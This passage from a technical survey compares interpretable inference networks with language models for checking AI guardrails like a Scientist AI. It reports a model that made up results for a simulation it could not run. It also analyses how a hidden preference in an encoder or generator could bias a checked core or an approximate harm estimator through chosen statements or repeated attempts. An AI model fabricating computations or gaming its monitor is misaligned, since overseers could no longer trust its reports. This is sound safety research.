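Wang and colleagues removed the sparsification block and kept only attention. Their network with CRATE's single-matrix heads scored 71.7% with 22 million parameters, compared with 79.5% for CRATE itself with 39 million. Their version with ordinary attention heads scored 69.5% with 15 million, compared with 72.4% for a ViT with 22 million. They describe the losses as slight, but the drop of nearly eight points from CRATE is not, although the difference in size accounts for some of it.

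Yang and colleagues also argue that CRATE-α stays interpretable as it grows, because its features outline objects in photographs without any training on outlines. On a standard segmentation test, the large CRATE-α had an average precision of 1.4 out of 100, compared with 1.0 for the original CRATE and 0.4 for a ViT. All three scores are very low. More importantly, outlining objects gives a verifier little evidence about whether the network follows its algorithm or has a preference about what people do with its answers.

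### Accuracy on text

The gap is larger in language. Yang and colleagues compared models by their average loss when predicting the next token of web text. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a loss of 2.85 with 124 million parameters. CRATE-α had 3.14 with 120 million, so it typically gave the correct token about three-quarters of the probability that GPT-2 did. CRATE-α's training stopped at 55% of the planned length, so a full run might have done better. The original CRATE, with only 60 million parameters, had 3.37.

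*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) trained CRATE on the Pile, a large text collection, and also found that it did not beat GPT-2, though their losses were close at every model size tested. CRATE learned more slowly, and its loss was still falling after 160 billion tokens, when GPT-2's had nearly levelled off. The paper suggests that forcing most of the internal values to zero may itself worsen next-token prediction.

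Wang and colleagues' language models help show where the loss in capability comes from. One version has ordinary attention heads but, unlike GPT-2, no separate per-token network. The others also lack that network and, like CRATE, use one matrix per head. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, and the Children's Book Test tests whether it can fill in a missing name.

| Model | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy | Missing names | Loss on Wikipedia text |
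|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.40 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| Attention only, ordinary heads | 122 million | 0.38 | 0.82 | 4.19 |
| Attention only, one matrix per head | 102 million | 0.25 | 0.74 | 4.65 |
| Attention only, one matrix per head, larger | 182 million | 0.29 | 0.77 | 4.22 |

Removing the per-token network hardly affected performance at a similar parameter count. Using one matrix per head hurt it a lot, and adding 80 million parameters didn't make up for this on LAMBADA. The single matrix lets people read a head as a projection onto a subspace, so the feature that makes the design easier to interpret also reduces its performance. However, the larger model had a lower loss than GPT-2 on one newspaper collection (5.08 against 5.75).

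All of these baselines are small and old. None of the derived language models above has more than 182 million parameters, and the largest CRATE-α for images has 527 million. Yang and colleagues note that researchers had already scaled a standard ViT to 22 billion parameters. Extrapolating from a close result at the size of GPT-2 to models many times larger is risky, because the gap could widen or narrow.

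### Questions that come without a model

So far, both kinds of network could at least attempt the same task. Bengio and colleagues want a Scientist AI to help researchers form and test hypotheses, and to estimate the probability that an action proposed by an AI agent would cause harm. Suppose the agent wants to run a script that deletes old files from a company's server. The relevant unknowns include whether a backup exists, whether anyone still uses the files, whether the law requires the company to keep them, and what the agent is trying to do. The question is posed in text and code, without a factor graph, and no list of variables is obviously complete.

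Someone could write a factor graph for this case, but they would have to decide in advance what could matter. In the lawn example, wrongly leaving out the link between two causes changed the answer from 0.049 to 0.236. The next request might concern a chemical order or a change to a payment system, and would need a different graph.

A graph may be unusable even if it leaves nothing out. Exact inference sums out one variable at a time, and each sum needs a table with an entry for every combination of values of that variable and the remaining variables connected to it. On a 10-by-10 grid of yes-or-no variables, going row by row, the largest table has 2^11 (2,048) entries. On a 100-by-100 grid, it has 2^101. If 100 variables are all directly connected to one another, the first table has 2^100 entries. Belief propagation avoids these large tables, but on a densely connected graph it may settle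 on a wrong answer, as it did with four variables.

The CLRS benchmark and the decoding experiments do not measure this limit, because both supply the structure of the task. A score of 97% on thirty textbook algorithms does not show how a network would handle the deletion script, because the benchmark provides a graph and the script does not come with one.

### How well language models approximate a posterior

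Language models accept the question about the script without any reformulation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, measured how close such unconstrained systems come to Bayesian inference. They used problems whose correct posterior they could compute and a game for which they could check only consistency.

In the computable problems, called ProteinWorld, the model had to identify an invented protein. Each of five worlds had eight possible proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The prompt gave the prior, the distribution of every attribute for every protein, and how each experiment depends on the attributes. Every protein in each world was the correct answer once, for 40 runs in total. A formula gives the exact posteriors for an easy version of the problems, but none exists for a hard version, so its reference answer came from simulation.

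A smaller example with four proteins shows the calculation required in the easy version. The proteins are equally likely beforehand, and an experiment measures one attribute at −1.466. That value has a density of 0.354 under Xylocorein's distribution (mean −0.784, variance 0.430) and 0.012 under Nebulase's (mean 0.943, variance 0.808). It is practically impossible under the other two. The posterior probability is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967, for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

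Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357 when it had to reply immediately. It ranked the proteins correctly but gave odds of about 2 to 1, while the evidence supports 29 to 1. When it could write out intermediate steps first, it gave 0.967 and 0.033.

The same was true across the easy problems, where none of the five models tested without reasoning updated accurately. The probability they assigned to the true protein ended up more than 0.3 below that of an exact Bayesian system. With reasoning on, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the exact system did. Its remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or cases where it hit its length limit. The models also wasted thousands of tokens rechecking correct answers.

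#### Answers that look computed

Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on the hard problems with and without the ability to run code. The table shows one example after two experiments.

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
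| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, the model recognised that the sum was intractable and that it should sample. It could not run a simulation, so it described one and made up the results. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and gave zero probability to two that together should have had 42%. This error is especially damaging because multiplying zero by later evidence always gives zero. With code, the model wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and every answer was within 0.014 of the reference.

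Not every model invented results. Gemma recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation. But for a guardrail, inventing results is a worse failure than belief propagation's errors in a triangle, which have a known cause and direction. The invented posterior for one protein was 0.847 when it should have been 0.261, and a reader couldn't tell from the numbers that no calculation had been done.

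#### Consistency between conversations

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether the models' probabilities for future events obeyed basic rules. If a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, someone can sell it bets on both for 1.10 and pay out only 1. The team built 30 scenarios around such inconsistencies. When asked for the related probabilities in separate conversations, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and rule. When asked within one conversation, Gemini broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

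Consistency therefore came largely from seeing the earlier answers. The Scientist AI is supposed to answer each query without any memory of the others, but its probabilities still have to be consistent. The separate conversations match that design more closely, and the unconstrained models did badly in them. The rain network's nine answers can't conflict in this way, because they all come from the same six numbers.

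The study's ProteinWorld task is mainly calculation, which a legible algorithm can already do, because the prompt contains the full model of the task. In the other game, Twenty Questions, the language model guesses an animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody could write down the true probability of every answer for every animal, so the reference posterior used the language model's own estimates. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent with its estimates for up to ten questions. This shows that its updates follow from its beliefs about animals, but a model with badly wrong beliefs could also pass.

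### The work of supplying an algorithm

Legible designs also require people to do work that training would otherwise do. For example, someone has to compute ALISTA's matrix W before training can start. In the form that Melnyk and Neumayer give, this is a linear program with about 125,000 unknowns and half a million constraints for inputs of 250 numbers and codes of 500. They suggest an easier substitute that minimises a sum of squares. They also point out that the learned methods they cover need known objects or clean measurements to train on. Training with only noisy measurements is still possible, but brings further difficulties.

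The design work may not transfer to the next problem. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's design, for example, works only for insertion sort. Their network, the finite-state networks and the extracted controllers also learned from records of a correct program running, so the designers already had such a program for each task.

One reason to train a network when the program already exists is speed, since a trained LISTA needs far fewer steps than ISTA. Another is that the stated model may be wrong in ways that learning can partly correct, as in the decoding tests with bursts of interference. A third is the hope that a processor trained on synthetic problems will work on raw data that no program accepts. If none of these reasons applies, the ordinary program takes fewer resources and is easier to verify than a network that imitates it.

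Ordinary language models have started to reduce the effort this work takes. Gemini wrote the sampling program for ProteinWorld from a description of the problem in its prompt, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the correctness proofs for Papazov and colleagues' extracted tables. People still have to check both, but checking a page of code or a finite list of cases takes less time than producing it.

### How the gap has moved

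On fixed benchmarks, the accuracy gap has narrowed. The derived vision transformers were 1.6 points behind in a matched comparison and 0.6 behind in a later one, though the two comparisons used different training data and model sizes. On the textbook algorithms of CLRS-30, the best average rose from about 51% in 2022 to 97% in 2026. Some of the gain in both cases came from relaxing the features that made the networks readable. CRATE-α moved towards the standard transformer block, and the best CLRS networks mostly trained without hints. The fully certified networks are still small. The largest graphs on which Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested theirs had 1,600 nodes.

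The gap between the range of problems that language models and legible inference networks can handle has probably widened. Language models got easy posteriors badly wrong when they had to answer immediately, but they now compute them almost exactly after reasoning, and they can approximate intractable ones with code. Legible inference networks have become faster and better understood over the same period, but they still need someone else to write the factor graph.

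Several missing comparisons would help settle this. Yang and colleagues' closest match between CRATE-α and a ViT uses a single amount of training data, so it can't show whether the derived structure helps when data are scarce, as the lawn example suggests it should. Measuring how much capability the design gives up in a modern language model would require training CRATE-α to completion on language, at sizes well above GPT-2's. Filbry and colleagues did not test a legible network alongside the language models. On the easy version of ProteinWorld, a legible network with the same distributions would be exact. A more informative test would give both kinds of system an ordinary written description that omits the probabilities, in a setting where the experimenters know the true ones.

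## Combining a checked core with unchecked parts

The legible networks with the strongest guarantees need someone to prepare their inputs. Several designs therefore combine them with networks that accept any input but lack such guarantees, in the hope that a small part that people can check will make the whole system trustworthy. Whether this works depends on how much the unchecked parts can still influence the answer.

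### A learned encoder in front of an algorithm

One way to run an algorithm on raw data is to train a network to predict the algorithm's ordinary inputs, such as one travel time per road, and then run the exact algorithm on them. Veličković and Blundell argue against this because the algorithm uses every predicted number as if it were exact, so with too little data it finds the best route for the wrong travel times. They propose instead to freeze a trained processor and train a new encoder that passes it long vectors.

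Deac, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners*, tested the plan with value iteration. They trained a graph network to carry out value iteration on randomly generated problems, then froze it, because training it on rewards could have made it follow value iteration less closely. In the full system, an encoder turns the current situation into a vector, and a learned transition model predicts the vector that each action would lead to. The frozen graph network then runs a few steps over these vectors, and a final network chooses an action.

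On CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a cart with a maximum score of 200, the system averaged 199.2 after training on only 10 recorded attempts. The same agent without the planning parts averaged 104.6, and one that ran a fixed planning formula on single predicted numbers averaged 117.1. The gain was smaller on a spaceship-landing task, at 99.3 against 90.5. Deac and colleagues also compared the frozen network with exact value iteration on problems with known answers. The network did worse on clean inputs but better once they added enough noise.

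Others have reused cores in the same way. *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) trains a core on the bottleneck calculation from the 1955 railway study. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a test of this core on graphs of blood vessels in the brain.

### Joining a core to a language model

In *Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, Bounsi, Markeeva and colleagues (2024) connected a language model with 70 million parameters to a frozen core trained on the thirty CLRS algorithms. The language model reads a problem as text, the core receives the same problem as a graph, and extra attention layers let the language model use the core's vectors. The training problems had up to 12 items. At sizes 10 and 14, which were not used in training, the combined system beat the language model alone by more than 20 percentage points in several of the benchmark's eight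 families of algorithms. The core did not help on tasks that involve searching a list for a position, such as binary search.

The language model still wrote the answers, so the core could not make them reliable. In an early version, the combined system scored near zero on new sizes wherever the language model alone did. This improved only after Bounsi and colleagues changed how the language model numbers the positions in its text. Someone must also supply the graph, so the system doesn't solve the problem of turning an ordinary question into an algorithm's input. *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) joins a core to the larger Llama-3-8B and reports that training was faster when the core's vectors were placed directly beside the text, without extra attention layers.

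*Neural Algorithmic Reasoners informed Large Language Model for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design to steer groups of robots across a grid without collisions. With ten robots on an empty 20-by-20 grid, GPT-3.5 alone succeeded 62.5% of the time and the combined system 80%. But this system has no algorithmic core for a verifier to check, because its graph network learned to predict an expert planner's moves, not the planner's intermediate steps, and another trained layer produces the final moves. The paper also compares the system's success rates only with those of language models, so they don't show how well the graph network would do by itself.

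### What a certificate for the core leaves out

Even if the core came with a proof, an unchecked encoder could determine the result. Suppose an encoder estimates road lengths from traffic cameras and passes them to a certified Bellman-Ford network. On the four-node road graph, if the encoder outputs 4 instead of 2 for the road between A and B, the core correctly computes from its input that the direct road from S to A is the shortest route, although the route through B is actually shorter. In a legible planner, a verifier could find a penalty like this added length in the reward table. Here it would be spread over the encoder's weights, and it might appear only in certain weather.

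Correct final answers don't show that the encoder is right either. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) discusses reasoning shortcuts, in which an encoder assigns the wrong concepts and the system still reaches the right answers. It notes that in many tasks the training data don't contain enough information to identify the right concepts. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Stopping is correct for both, so training on the decision to stop doesn't correct the confusion. The confusion would become dangerous if someone reused the encoder in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights.

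*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In one example, an encoder labels pictures of the digits 0 to 3, and the labels of each pair of pictures in the training data must add up to 3. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 does not break this rule. Of the 24 ways to give the four digits different labels, eight satisfy it. If the training data also include a 0 paired with a 1, with labels that must add up to 1, and a 0 paired with a 2, with labels that must add up to 2, only the correct labelling remains. When the rules are this simple, a builder can count the labellings that satisfy them before training.

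A preference could also go around the core. In Deac and colleagues' system, the final network receives the encoder's vector directly as well as the core's output. In tests on small mazes, a linear formula could read the true value of each position almost perfectly from the core's output, and somewhat less accurately from the encoder's vector. This is good evidence that the core's output contains the right values, but the final network need not rely on them. (The system is a planner trained on rewards, so it has goals in any case.)

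Long vectors create another gap. A proof about the core covers only the inputs that its original encoder could produce, and a new encoder may send it vectors outside that range even if the core's weights are frozen. A builder who needs the proof to hold should make the encoder output the algorithm's ordinary numbers, which people can compare with measurements, and accept the loss of information that Veličković and Blundell warn about.

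### Checking the answer instead of the network

A simple program can check a set of robot moves for collisions, whatever system proposed them, by confirming that no two robots end up in the same cell or swap cells. When a program can check a whole answer this way, the network's internal computation matters much less.

Sparse coding has a complete check, which the section on unrolling used to confirm the code (0.9, 0, 0) by hand. It works for any proposed code, whatever network produced it. No column's inner product with the part of the input that the code leaves unexplained may exceed the penalty, and for a column in use it must equal the penalty. Because the Lasso objective is convex, a code that meets both conditions is the best possible one. Both are necessary. For the same input, (1, 0), the proposal (0.95, 0, 0) gives inner products of 0.05, 0 and 0.03. These are all below the penalty,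 so the proposal meets the first condition but fails the second, and its objective is 0.09625 when the best possible is 0.095. With inputs of 250 numbers and 500 columns, the check takes about 250,000 multiplications, roughly as many as one iteration of ISTA.

Shortest routes are just as easy to check when all road lengths are positive. Proposed distances of 3, 1 and 4 for A, B and C are right if no road gives a shorter way to any of them and each distance equals a neighbour's distance plus the length of the road between them. The program looks at each of the five roads once.

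Some checks put an upper limit on how far an answer is from the best one. In the vertex cover example, the edge prices added up to 5, which proves that no cover costs less than 5. A proposed cover that costs 6 therefore costs at most 20% more than the cheapest one. He and Vitercik's network lost the general guarantee of the algorithm it was built to follow when it departed from that algorithm, but a builder could also run the ordinary algorithm and use its prices to give a guarantee for each answer.

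A hidden preference in the proposing network can then affect only which of the answers that pass the check it proposes. If the road between A and B had length 3, both routes from S to A would have length 4, and the network could always choose the one that passes a particular shop. If the check tolerates small errors, the network can also choose among nearly optimal answers. The builder should therefore write an explicit rule for breaking ties and keep the tolerance small.

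### Falling back to the classical step

Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, built a check into each iteration of a learned solver. At every iteration, a learned update proposes a new code y. The safeguard applies one classical step T, such as an iteration of ISTA, to y and measures how far y moves. A correct solution would not move at all. The solver accepts y if

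‖y − T(y)‖ ≤ αμ,

where α is a constant below 1 and μ is a reference value based on the movement at earlier accepted steps. Otherwise it discards y and applies T to the previous code.

The one-layer shortcut from the section on unrolling, with a step of 4.5 and a threshold of 3.6, shows how this works. For the input (1, 0), it proposes the exact solution, which T does not move, so the solver accepts it. For the input (2, 0), it proposes (5.4, 0, 1.8). T would move this code by 3.03 but the starting code of zeros by only 1.10, so the solver rejects the proposal and takes ISTA's first step, (0.95, 0, 0.55), instead.

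For convex problems that meet some standard conditions, Heaton and colleagues prove that the codes approach the set of solutions however badly the learned updates behave. If the safeguard keeps accepting learned updates forever, μ falls to zero, which forces the movement to zero too. If it eventually stops accepting them, the solver takes only classical steps from then on, and those converge. Because μ reflects earlier steps, the solver can accept an update that makes the code temporarily worse. They allow this because a good learned solver sometimes passes through poor intermediate codes.

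In the paper's tests, learned solvers needed orders of magnitude less computation than classical ones on data like the training data. ALISTA by itself diverged on codes with larger values than those in training and twice as many nonzero entries. The safeguarded version converged on these codes and used the fallback only at iterations 2, 7 and 12. An image denoiser trained on one kind of noise and tested on another needed the fallback more often.

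Simpler safeguards also exist. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) uses a test based on the loss, which takes less computation. The guard switches from a learned optimiser, a network that adjusts another network's weights, to a standard method when the learned one does badly. The method in *Learning Algorithm Hyperparameters for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization* (2024) learns steps longer than classical theory allows. It returns permanently to a safe step if an update performs poorly, for example if the objective rises by a set factor in one iteration. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) describes another approach, which keeps each learned update close to one that is known to converge.

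The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many iterations, so a safeguarded solver may still have the wrong code after 16. The builder should check the final code too. With a learned denoiser, the objective may have several local minima, and the safeguard would accept any of them. A hidden preference could then determine which one the solver reaches.

### Why a probability is harder to check

Anyone can recompute what a sparse code leaves unexplained, but there is no similar quantity to compute for a proposed probability of 0.645. A fast way to check probabilities would also be a fast way to compute them. If a program could quickly tell whether a proposed probability is within 0.01 of the correct one, trying 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99 would find the answer in at most 50 attempts. This method doesn't work for a sparse code, because a list of 500 numbers has far too many possible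 values to try.

Computing even a rough marginal is intractable in general. Suppose we add a variable, A, to any logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables. We give a score of 1 to every combination in which A is "yes" and the formula is true, and to the single combination in which A and all the other variables are "no". Every other combination scores 0. Small factors are enough to express these rules. If the formula has N solutions, the probability that A is "yes" is N/(N + 1), which is 0 if there are no solutions and at least 0.5 otherwise. Estimating this probability to within 0.2 would therefore show whether the formula has a solution, and no known method answers that question quickly for every formula. Bengio and colleagues propose limiting the damage from approximation errors by using conservative margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large.

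A strong enough prover can overcome this obstacle. Protocols known since the early 1990s let a prover that can compute the entire sum convince a much weaker verifier by answering a series of random questions. But the prover needs exact partial sums over enormous numbers of combinations, which an approximate inference network does not compute.

A verifier can partly check an answer from belief propagation by testing whether the messages have settled, but a wrong answer can pass this test, as the four-variable example showed. Simulation works for the lawn example, where about 35,500 simulated mornings include 10,000 wet ones, enough to estimate the probability of 0.645 with a standard error of 0.005. It becomes impractical with 100 independent observations that each have a probability of one half, because only about one simulation in 10^30 would match them all.

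The closest equivalent to a safeguarded solver is Markov chain Monte Carlo with a learned network that proposes each move. A simple rule accepts or rejects the move by comparing scores, a comparison in which the intractable total Z cancels out. In the long run, the frequencies are exact for any network whose proposals can eventually reach every combination, but no general test shows when the run has been long enough. In the four-variable example, changing one variable when all four are "yes" lowers the score from 4,096 to 64, so the rule accepts such a move only one time in 64, and the chain can stay near one cluster of combinations. A network that rarely proposed combinations with a certain outcome could make that outcome look improbable.

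### A free generator and a neutral estimator

The Scientist AI's guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm, and no simple program can check that estimate. Fornasiere and colleagues assign the check to the learned estimator. Only the estimator would then have to be neutral, and the generator may propose even misleading or self-serving arguments. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

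The laws of probability support this division of labour. For any statement z that the generator proposes,

P(rain | wet) = P(z | wet) · P(rain | z, wet) + P(not z | wet) · P(rain | not z, wet).

If z is "the sprinkler ran", the exact probabilities give 0.297 × 0.236 + 0.703 × 0.818 = 0.645. Any other statement would give the same answer, so the generator can't bias an exact estimator by choosing a particular statement.

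With an approximate estimator, the generator's choice of statements does matter. Suppose the estimator gives 0.25 instead of 0.297 for the probability that the sprinkler ran. Calculating the probability of rain from that figure then gives 0.67, although the estimator's direct answer may still be 0.645. A generator that favoured forecasts of rain could choose statements whose errors make rain seem more likely. Bengio and colleagues' training objective penalises such inconsistencies, which should make them smaller, but finite training won't remove them all. The system also has to account for explanations that the generator leaves out. If the generator never proposed dew and the system weighed only the proposed explanations, it would put the probability of rain at 0.740.

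Repeated attempts are another weakness. If the estimator wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a generator that proposes 100,000 such plans will get about ten approved. A generator can also search far outside the queries that the estimator's accuracy guarantee covers. Bengio and colleagues place adversarial queries outside the scope of their safety argument. A builder can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and investigating when the estimator rejects many proposals in a row.

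The same estimator also serves as the guardrail that decides whether to release its own answers, so one distortion in its weights could affect both the answers and the decision to release them. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that the estimator might end up with unstated preferences. They expect the system's stated reasoning to make these harder to hide, but the probabilities attached to that reasoning come from the same weights. The safety of the design depends on what the estimator computes, and splitting off the generator gives no evidence about that. The evidence has to come from a certificate for the estimator or an argument about its training, such as LawZero's bound.

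The builder can move some of the estimator's work to parts that are easier to check. If the generator writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, an ordinary proof checker can verify every step. The estimator then only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the user's question.

### Choosing a design

The best choice depends mostly on whether a simple program can check the answer, and then on who can supply the model.

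| Task | Suitable design | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a route, a sparse code or a formal proof | Any network, with a check on each answer and, where possible, a classical fallback | The statement of the problem, ties and tolerances |
| A known calculation on raw data, such as routing from traffic cameras | A learned encoder that outputs readable numbers, followed by an ordinary program or a certified core | The encoder's accuracy, including on unusual inputs, and any path around the core |
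| Probabilities in a small or sparsely connected model | Exact sums, with a language model drafting the factor graph if that saves work | The variables, the links between them and the numbers in the factors |
| Open-ended questions about the probability of harm | A generator and an estimator, with conservative thresholds | The estimator itself |

The encoder with long vectors suits tasks where accuracy with little data matters more than assurance, such as the control games Deac and colleagues tested. It is a poor choice for a guardrail because nobody can compare the vectors with anything measurable.

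Builders can often turn part of an open-ended question into one with a checkable answer. For the script that deletes old files from a company's server, an ordinary program can confirm that a recent backup contains every file on the list and that the files can be restored. It can also move the files to a holding area for 30 days before deleting them. The estimator still has to estimate whether the law requires the company to keep the files and what the agent is trying to do, but an error in either estimate is much less likely to cause a permanent loss.
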